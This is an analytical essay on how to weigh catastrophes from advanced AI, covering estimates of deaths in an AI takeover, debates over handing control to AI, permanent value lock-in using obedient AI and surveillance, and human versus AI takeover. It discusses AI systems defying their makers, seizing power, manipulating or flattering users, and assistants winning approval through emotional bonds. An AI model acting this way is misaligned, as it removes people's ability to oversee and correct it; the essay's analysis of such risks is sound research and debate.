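John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, argued that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He reasoned that humans would fight back if an AI were boiling the oceans, so the AI would either lose or have to remove the human threat completely. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubted that a rogue AI would calculate how many galaxies it would give up by sparing humanity, because current AI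 systems that defy people have usually fallen into a deluded or malicious persona.

He gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. From these he calculates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people in expectation. He seems to assume that none of the 63 per cent involves a takeover, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89 per cent if the outcomes in the 8 per cent kill half of all people on average. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, expected deaths in a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent.

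Levin's two peaks can also be reconciled with Greenblatt's estimate. An average of 35 per cent dead could come from many takeovers that kill almost nobody and a smaller number that kill almost everybody, rather than from a typical takeover killing about a third of people.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

In 2023 Christiano published guesses that treat AI takeover, mass death and a ruined future as distinct outcomes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people would die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete at 20 per cent. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 percentage points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars and terrorism, accounted for the remaining 9.

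He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same ten years much higher, at 46 per cent. This consisted of the 22 per cent for takeover, the 9 per cent for other mass death, and another 15 per cent for people damaging the future in other ways, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. More than half of the 46 per cent involved no mass death, so ranking threats only by the number of deaths would have missed most of the risk he saw.

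Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and they are now more than three years old. They are more useful for showing how his probabilities differ between outcomes than as a current forecast.

### When the chance of extinction changes priorities

Greenblatt argues that his estimate should affect few decisions, because on typical worldviews it makes little practical difference whether a takeover has a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. Christiano and Soares say similar things about their own priorities. Soares writes in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* that the fate of a few survivors matters little compared with making the rest of the universe wonderful. A commenter objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares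 suspects that those people would change their minds if they thought about it more.

Let *q* be the chance that a takeover causes extinction, which has a weight of 1, and let *d* be the weight of a takeover that leaves survivors. The average weight of takeover is then

$$s=q+(1-q)d$$

The table shows how much this changes for three values of *d*.

| Weight of a takeover with survivors, *d* | *q* = 10% | *q* = 25% | *q* = 90% |
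|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The top row suits someone who cares mostly about the long-term future. If survivors get a billionth of the resources and the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with the rest, humanity's survival saves very little of that future. If the AI systems do create something valuable, extinction and disempowerment both get lower weights, and the difference between them stays small. The bottom row suits someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today. Greenblatt estimates that takeovers that stop short of extinction kill 35 per cent of people, so *d* is 0.35. With a 25 per cent chance of extinction, the average weight is 0.51, which equals his estimate of expected deaths.

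Suppose a takeover has a probability of 3 per cent and an engineered pandemic that kills everyone has a probability of 2 per cent. In the top two rows, the takeover has the larger expected loss at every value of *q* shown. In the bottom row, the pandemic has the larger expected loss if *q* is below about 49 per cent, and the takeover does if *q* is above that. Greenblatt's claim holds if losing control accounts for most of the harm, but not if the loss of present lives does. The survey participants who didn't share Parfit's view of extinction, even after a reminder about the long-term future, may well be closer to the bottom row.

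The difference is larger for work that would save lives without preventing a takeover, such as making it more likely that a misaligned AI cares slightly about people. If such work cut the chance of extinction from 25 to 12.5 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss from takeover by less than 1 per cent in the top row and by 16 per cent in the bottom row.

### Control handed over willingly

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give up control on purpose. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show machines are safer, people who insist on driving cause avoidable deaths.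 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the account of his views the same day. In February, he had said society would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, though he had also said people should stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions than AI. In his reply, which Mills (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.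 Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's distinction is less clear for a whole economy than for a single drug or car. If AI systems complete nearly all the tasks in finance, science and administration, people may still hold every formal office but understand very little of what they approve. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something like this more than killer robots. Gradual disempowerment would also look like this from inside a government.

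The moral disagreement is about whether self-determination matters apart from its results. Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", which implies that it does. Someone who cares only about welfare might give a handover to a wise and kind AI a severity weight below zero, since the world would be better than the reference future. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to this. In a passage that Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*, he says he would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of the AI's alignment, and when most of humanity would get to consent. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other once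 superintelligence exists, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says many people in the industry think this way. He told a lecture audience that they agree because handover seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes the idea. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he writes that every alternative he knows of is either at least as bad or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

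If people are going to build superintelligence, and handover is inevitable once it exists, then handover is part of the reference future rather than a threat to it. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, a future under a benevolent AI is worth 60, and a future after a misaligned takeover is worth 10. With benevolent handover as the reference, takeover has a weight of 0.83 and handover has a weight of zero. If people could realistically decide not to build superintelligence and keep control, the reference future is worth 100, so takeover has a weight of 0.9 and benevolent handover has a weight of 0.4.

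## How values and institutions could become permanent

A mistake that makes the world 5 per cent worse and is never corrected eventually does more harm than a disaster that halves the value of the world for a century before people recover. Suppose every century is equally valuable. The disaster destroys half a century's worth of value, while the mistake destroys a twentieth of a century's worth every century, so the losses are equal after a thousand years. Over a million years, the loss from the mistake is 500 centuries' worth, a thousand times the loss from the disaster. Measured as the share of the million years' value that is lost, the severity weights are 0.05 for the mistake and 0.00005 for the disaster.

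This result depends on a long future. A constant risk of extinction gives a temporary disaster more weight, as it did for Parfit's 99 per cent war. At a risk of 10 per cent a century, the temporary disaster and the permanent mistake both have a weight of 0.05. At 20 per cent, the disaster is worse because its weight rises to 0.1 while the mistake's stays the same.

It also requires a mistake that lasts, and no regime has lasted on anything like this timescale. Nazi Germany, for example, ended after 12 years, though Hitler had claimed it would last a thousand.

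### How an institution could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove most of the reasons regimes have fallen. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and its argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

A permanent institution needs an exact record of its founders' values. Written records are not detailed enough, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. AGI would let an institution store a whole mind and consult it about new cases. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. Computers can protect such a file from random damage by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If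 each copy has a 1 per cent chance of a particular error between checks, the chance that the error affects most of the copies is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single fire or meteor could destroy them all.

Stored minds would make death and succession much less important. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that suggests a smaller effect, since the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people didn't age.

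Someone also has to act on the stored values. Past governments relied on soldiers, police and officials with their own wishes, and coups often succeeded because those people joined in or did nothing. AI systems could do these jobs instead, if people learn how to make them reliably pursue the goals they are given. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime that wanted to last would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and their values would only have to be close to the founders' values. A regime that had banned competing AI could also use very slow and expensive ways of checking its systems. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world if people can't solve even this version. Progress on alignment therefore makes AI takeover less likely but makes this kind of lock-in possible.

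Finally, the institution has to defend itself. The argument assumes it starts with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Foreigners have ended or changed many regimes. Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old, and Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government wouldn't face that danger. It could prevent revolts by having loyal AI systems watch the population, in the extreme case with one system per person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. The extreme version therefore needs much cheaper computing. The authors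 expect that to come, but they think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

Natural disasters would matter less to such an institution than to humans, because AI systems don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if volcanic dust blocked the Sun. New technology has also changed people's values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. But the authors doubt that any invention would let a powerless group overthrow an institution that already controlled unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems. The main remaining threats would be powerful aliens and, in the very long run, the end of usable energy.

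### Whether anyone would build one

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are most confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve this by stagnating completely. Leaving aside the possibility of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

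These judgements can't be used directly as the probability in the benefit formula. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that lock-in is feasible, a 20 per cent chance that someone would then carry it out, and a 50 per cent chance that the values they chose would be seriously flawed. The probability of flawed-value lock-in is then 6 per cent. Lock-in could also be good if people permanently protected human rights, or made a system that only voting or moral reflection could change.

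There are some reasons to expect attempts at lock-in. Many rulers have wanted to control the distant future, and a society made rich by AI could more easily afford to try. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that an open society could choose lock-in in any year, whereas a locked-in society may never reopen. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of lock-in each year would add up to 63 per cent over a thousand years. However, Finnveden and colleagues consider agreement between powerful groups a larger obstacle than cost, and accept that almost nobody might want an institution they couldn't change if they changed their minds.

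The philosopher William MacAskill is more willing to say that lasting effects are likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement and depends heavily on AI soon causing very rapid technological change. In a summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will start within ten years.

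### Other ways to make power or values last

Values and institutions could become permanent without a single world government. Two countries could sign a treaty and give their armies and police forces AI systems designed to obey the treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems. A country could also bind itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also harmed the country itself.

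Rulers might stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. People might also choose the values of their successors, including AI systems and perhaps their own children. A dictator who could do this would need no secret police, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. A democracy could also make its values permanent if each generation designed the next to agree with it.

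Some people might make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose never to doubt again. Someone who chose to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey would have little reason to reverse the choice. This would matter most if such people held power for a very long time.

Space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Allocating star systems first-come, first-served would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest. Within the solar system, a country or company that gained a billion times the solar energy that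 reaches Earth might outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. The essay suggests delaying large-scale settlement to keep options open.

### Drift, competition and later generations

Storing an AI system perfectly wouldn't guarantee that its values stay the same while it runs. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so learning something new can change what a person wants. If AI systems work the same way, error correction won't prevent such changes, because it repairs random damage, not the effects of learning.

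Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original system for each important decision, briefing several copies in different ways and checking whether they agree. The institution could also reset its other AI systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. Testing could still miss bad behaviour that appears only in situations the testers can't simulate, so the institution would need good tools for interpreting the system's internal workings. As a last resort, it could ban philosophy or stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think these methods would more likely than not be enough, but they can't rule out every source of drift. If progress stopped before a civilisation learned to leave Earth, that civilisation would end when the planet became uninhabitable.

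Competition is harder to remove. Karnofsky notes that a government with total control at home could still lose a war. War might stop being a source of change if AI gave one country a technological lead equivalent to several centuries, or if the major powers divided up the galaxy and could enforce the agreement. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether institutions with conflicting values would instead evolve by natural selection. Karnofsky had considered something similar, and thought the result might be quite predictable, with most of the galaxy going to beings that do little except compete for resources. That could be a permanent loss that nobody chose, and preventing it might require stronger central institutions, which would make a permanent dictatorship easier to create.

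Later generations might also undo whatever earlier ones decide. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that the intended effects of present actions will almost certainly disappear over a billion years. If an effect has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing each century, its chance of lasting that long is one in 2^10,000,000. Even if that risk is 1 per cent per million years, the effect has a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

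That last figure understates how serious lock-in would be. A lock-in with a 1 per cent chance of ending in each million years would last about 100 million years on average. Over a billion-year future, it would do about a tenth as much harm as one that never ended.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of washing out stays constant. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 5 per cent chance of failing at each stage, it would still have a 36 per cent chance of completing twenty stages, which together last more than ten million years. No one knows whether any government could keep doubling the time for which it is secure.

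Schwitzgebel doubts that people today could bind creative and intelligent descendants to their values forever. His doubt is stronger for good values than for bad ones, because people with good values would probably want their descendants to think freely, but a tyrant could try to create descendants who never questioned the regime.

He also doubts that anyone can know which actions would be good for the world in a billion years. If humans died out, for example, the descendants of dolphins might build a happier and longer-lasting civilisation. According to *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill respond to the problem of washing out by arguing that people can aim for or avoid states that tend to persist once the world enters them. This requires a judgement about which persistent states are better, but not a detailed forecast of the distant future.

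The effects of extinction may not be permanent either. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations were as good as a human one on average, preventing human extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than if no other civilisation replaced ours. Extinction's severity weight would then fall from 1 to 0.25, below that of a lock-in that permanently destroyed half of the future's value.

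### Separate weights for full and partial lock-in

Ord defines lock-in as a state in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues instead say that a feature becomes locked in when people's uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. They avoid Ord's definition because it is often unclear who could change what. For example, rulers might be able to change a society but never want to.

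Uncertainty can fall by any amount, so MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and path-dependence, in which early events affect later ones without fully determining them. For example, it might matter for a very long time whether the United States or China became dominant after the invention of aligned superintelligence, even if the winner's system of government later changed greatly.

Partial persistence should get a lower severity weight than full lock-in. Tarsney's model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* offers a way to calculate it. Preventing a bad constitution has a lasting benefit only if the constitution would have survived and the world wouldn't soon have adopted something equally bad anyway. Tarsney adds the yearly rates of these two kinds of event to get a single rate, *r*. Let *f* be the share of value that the constitution destroys while it lasts, and let *T*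 be the length of the future in years. If every year is equally valuable, the severity weight is

$$s=f\times\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

The table applies this to a constitution that destroys half of the value of each year, in a future that lasts a million years.

| Yearly rate, *r* | Average time before the difference ends | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 years | 0.32 |
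| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0005 |

A 50 per cent loss that lasts an average of 100,000 years gets the same weight as a permanent 5 per cent loss. A regime that survived for a thousand years would outlast almost any in history, but it would get only a thousandth of the weight of full lock-in.

Nobody will know the true rate in advance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent and a 90 per cent chance that it lasts a thousand years on average. Its expected weight is about 0.05, and nearly all of that comes from the chance of permanence. For a regime like this, knowing whether that chance is 1 or 10 per cent is therefore much more useful than knowing whether an impermanent version would last one thousand or two thousand years.

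The difference is even larger if civilisation spreads through space, because later years are then worth more than earlier ones. In Tarsney's model of steady expansion, the value of each year eventually grows with the cube of time. Over some ranges, a tenfold reduction in *r* makes a lasting improvement about ten thousand times more valuable.

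## Flawed values made permanent by AI that does what it is asked

People could lose most of a good future while keeping full control of their AI. Flawed-value lock-in occurs when AI systems faithfully do what their makers or users want, those people want something seriously mistaken, and the result is effectively permanent. Without permanence, it is an ordinary moral mistake, like many that later societies corrected.

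Calling a society's values "seriously mistaken" requires a standard to judge them by. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) allows people who believe in objective moral facts to use those facts as the standard, and people who don't to use the values they themselves would hold after ideal reflection. By either standard, a society's values can be mistaken even if everyone in it gets what they want.

| | What the AI systems do | Who ends up in power | Effect of research on obedience |
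|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Defy their makers | The AI systems | Makes it less likely |
| Coup using obedient AI | Help a few people seize power | Those few people | May make it easier |
| Flawed-value lock-in | Carry out their makers' or users' wishes | Anyone, including an elected government | Doesn't prevent it and may make it possible |

A coup can lead to flawed-value lock-in if the plotters have bad values and make them permanent. But many coups don't last, and a democracy could lock in a mistake without a coup. A society could also end up in a bad state that nobody chose, which isn't strictly flawed-value lock-in. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even AI aligned to particular people or groups might leave civilisation pursuing growth for its own sake.

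### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He first compares typical humans with typical AI systems. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers reward AI models for seeming kind and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson finds current models nicer and more patient than people.

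However, a typical person wouldn't seize the world, and perhaps a typical AI system wouldn't either. An AI takeover would show that training had gone badly wrong. Davidson also thinks AI values are harder to predict than human ones, so the systems that seized power might be far worse than average. His reply is that a takeover mainly shows that an AI wouldn't accept human control. Developers might fail to teach that and still succeed in teaching kindness. People who seize power are unusual too. They are more likely to be callous or manipulative, and some might torture people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI would have less reason to do. (A dictator with unlimited wealth would at least have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.)

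The weakest part of this argument is its reliance on today's friendly chatbots. Davidson acknowledges that future systems may get most of their later training from automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for getting things done. A system trained mainly this way might use the future for something nearly worthless to humans.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction, whereas people under a dictator keep some chance of a better future. Another answered that a dictator might replace everyone with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and smarter. A third thought the essay's arguments actually suggested that human takeover would be better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty.

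Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference future is worth 100. A human takeover has an 80 per cent chance of producing a world worth 50, a 15 per cent chance of one worth 10, and a 5 per cent chance of a sadistic regime worth −300. An AI takeover has a 40 per cent chance of producing a world worth 50 and a 60 per cent chance of leaving nothing of value. The severity weights are 0.735 for human takeover and 0.8 for AI takeover. If the chance of the sadistic regime rises to 7 per cent and the chance of the best human takeover outcome falls to 78 per cent, the weight for human takeover becomes 0.805, slightly worse than for AI takeover. The comparison can therefore depend on a small chance of extreme cruelty.

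It also affects how much alignment research is worth. On the first set of numbers, preventing an AI takeover saves 80 per cent of the reference future if things then go normally, but only 6.5 per cent if a dictator uses the newly obedient systems to seize power. Another LessWrong reader noted that research makes the most difference in worlds where alignment only just fails or only just succeeds. An AI that takes over in such a world is more likely to have kept some human values, which makes the takeover less severe than average.

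### How a mistake gets in and stays

Developers have to express what they want in a form that training can use, such as ratings or written principles. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this specification becomes dangerous when people stop updating it. Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, so any fixed ranking of them sacrifices something important. AI also changes the world that the specification was written for.

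Spizzirri uses consent as one example. Developers might require an assistant to get a user's approval before doing anything consequential. Assistants might later learn to build emotional bonds with users, because trusting users are easier to help. Users would then approve things they would once have refused. The assistants would still follow the rule, but it would no longer protect people's independence.

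Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that no fixed specification could work, and accepts that one is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor. The argument also doesn't show how much value an outdated specification would lose. That depends partly on how good the specification was to begin with, and researchers often say little about what they are trying to specify. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values, relying heavily on people's preferences instead. (The sample probably exaggerates this, because the researchers drew it from papers citing four influential works, mostly about training on human preferences.)

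Training an AI on people's preferences can accurately reproduce the majority's moral mistakes. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that accepted wrongs such as slavery or the subjugation of women. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays together, point out that these wrongs often weren't obvious even to the victims. Societies improved partly because victims could protest, strike and persuade. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do that, and neither could a digital mind designed never to complain.

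AI advisers might make these mistakes harder to notice. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant warned that AI could become much better at persuasion than at philosophy, because training works best when answers are quick to check. It might talk people into bad ideas or reassure them about bad ones they already had. Moorhouse found this worry reasonable, since people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like and an AI could learn to tell them what they want to hear. Another participant was more hopeful, saying that AI had been fairly good at philosophy so far and that philosophy doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

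Some people would choose AI that flatters them. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might do the same with AI. Flattering systems could also shape the next generation of models. Smart and colleagues note that developers are replacing human raters with AI systems, which could leave people with fewer ways to challenge a model's values.

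Digital minds are an especially difficult case because either denying or granting them rights could go badly. If the law treats them as property, they might suffer or have much worse lives than they could have had. If they get full voting rights, they might soon outvote humans, which would be disastrous on views that give human values special importance. A million AI systems that doubled in number every month would outnumber ten billion people within 14 months.

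### A happy society that misjudges its AI systems

In one hypothetical case, a trillion AI systems do nearly all the work in a peaceful federation of ten billion people. After years of free debate, a large majority of voters approved a constitution that requires the AI systems to promote the welfare and freedom of every person. It defines a person as a human being, because AI systems seemed to be mere tools at the time. The systems carry out these instructions well. Poverty and war have ended, and nearly everyone is happy.

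Some philosophers then argue, without being censored, that the AI systems are conscious. Voters ask their AI advisers, which answer that AI systems are tools because they learned from the judgements of earlier voters. Voters also ask the working systems, but developers trained those systems to describe themselves as contented tools, so they would give the same answer whatever their lives were like. A proposal to change the constitution fails because it needs a two-thirds majority and would make life less comfortable. The federation later settles other stars and sends each colony loyal AI systems that enforce the same constitution, after which no single vote could change it everywhere.

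Ordinary safety tests would find nothing wrong. The systems do what people ask, let people inspect them, and would shut down if told to.

How bad this outcome is depends on what the AI systems' lives are like. The values in the table are in billions of human lives. They are based on the assumptions that each human life is worth 1 and that good treatment would give each conscious AI system a life worth 0.5 without making humans worse off.

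| AI systems' lives under the constitution | Value of the federation | Value with good treatment | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Conscious, slightly good (0.1 each) | 110 | 510 | 0.78 |
| Conscious, slightly bad (−0.05 each) | −40 | 510 | 1.08 |

Suppose the chances of these three cases are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The average of the three weights is 0.45, but that understates the expected loss, because much more is at stake if the systems are conscious. The expected value is 260 with good treatment and 30 for the federation, so the severity weight is 0.88. Someone who thinks only humans matter would give the federation a weight of zero, and so would most of its citizens.

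### The case for a narrow target

The federation got nearly everything right except its treatment of AI, but it probably still lost most of what it could have achieved. MacAskill and Moorhouse think many mistakes could have this effect. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and "near-best" if it is worth at least 90 per cent as much. They argue that people are unlikely to reach either without deliberately aiming for it.

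Their main example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war and very little suffering even among animals. It might still fall far short, for example by staying in one solar system when billions of galaxies were available, or by banning the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural. Its people might devote themselves to pleasure when knowledge and friendship mattered too, or to achievement when only pleasure mattered.

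In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *N* factors, the expected value is

$$E(v)=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N$$

With five factors, the mean score is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. A single low score can ruin a future that does well on everything else. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

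Multiplying independent factors almost guarantees that good futures will be rare. But the factors may not be independent, since a wise and careful society might do well on all of them. If the five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be a sixth, more than five times as high as with independent factors. The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that the model is too optimistic, because scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe.

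MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for moral theories that would be easy to satisfy. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of what was possible, because humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies. A theory that puts a low ceiling on value can also be hard to satisfy. If it counts good and bad things separately, one star system's worth of bad things could spoil a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars.

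The target is wide on theories that let good things cancel out bad ones and then cap the difference humanity makes at a low level. The two authors find such theories implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. They also acknowledge that most people probably don't have values precise enough for any of these theories to describe. Their argument is therefore stronger against other philosophers' theories than against someone who simply thinks a hundred billion happy people would be enough.

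### Whether reflection and trade would correct the mistakes

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. People might likewise work out what a good future is and aim for it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought even a global dictator would probably do so.

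AI might help by clearing up factual errors, which cause many apparently moral disagreements. Extreme wealth might also help, because people who already have everything they want for themselves could spend nearly all the rest of their money on doing good, even if they care about it only slightly. Altruists might also save more than other people, and so control a growing share of the world's wealth.

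The two authors find these arguments only partly convincing. People who agree today may not have thought for very long, and their views may diverge with more reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some people might want their AI to advance their religion or ideology without ever questioning it. Wealth hasn't made billionaires mostly altruistic so far, since they give away about 6 per cent of the income their fortunes could produce.

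MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be so strange that people don't want to act on them. If there aren't, there is little reason for people with different starting points to end up with exactly the same values, and a narrow target requires close agreement. The opposing view is strongest if something about good experiences or good arguments would lead very different minds to the same conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is possible, and that people should give the possibility extra weight when deciding what to do, because their actions would accomplish more if it were true.

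Trade could make full agreement unnecessary. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of compromise the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. It works less well if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. It also requires people with good values to have bargaining power, which they might not have after a coup.

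Threats are a more serious problem. A group could threaten to cause suffering unless others gave it what it wanted. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst such threats, and the harm counted a hundred times as heavily as the same amount of good, it would outweigh all the good they did with the other 99 per cent.

### Why estimates of severity differ so much

A narrow target lowers the value of the reference future as well as the locked-in one, so it doesn't by itself give lock-in a high severity weight. MacAskill expects the future, if humanity survives, to be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible one. If the best is worth 100, a future without lock-in averages 8, and a flawed lock-in is worth 5, the weight is about 0.38. Someone who trusts reflection and trade might expect a future without lock-in to average 80, which raises the weight to 0.94. Optimists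 about moral progress should therefore give lock-in a higher severity weight, unless they think locked-in rulers would correct their own mistakes. They may also think a flawed lock-in is less likely.

Moral theories make an even larger difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse give illustrative values for several futures under three types of theory. Measured against the best feasible future, their values imply these severity weights:

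| Permanent future | No limit on good or bad | Limits on both | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.9999 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Worst feasible future | 2 | 2 | 10,001 |

A permanent common-sense utopia is thus a minor disappointment on two of the theories and nearly as bad as extinction on the other. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against treating a future with a low score as empty, since it could contain far more joy and discovery than all of history so far and still be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future. Someone who cares mainly that people have good lives might reasonably give this outcome a weight close to zero as a threat.

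The lower row of the table applies only if the locked-in values go beyond wasting an opportunity and cause suffering on a huge scale, for example through cruel punishments or the mistreatment of digital minds.

### What the proposed remedies assume

One common proposal is to keep AI correctable, so that people can stop it, retrain it or change its instructions. This helps only if somebody notices a mistake and wants to correct it. For decades, the federation's voters could have corrected their AI systems, but they chose not to.

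Developers' stated aims leave much the same gap. Smart and colleagues describe influential research in which Anthropic proposed that models should be helpful, honest and harmless. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 adds that they should not undermine human oversight of AI. An AI system in the federation could meet all of these aims as its citizens understood them. Whether it was really harmless would depend on whether harm to AI systems counted, and the citizens were wrong about that.

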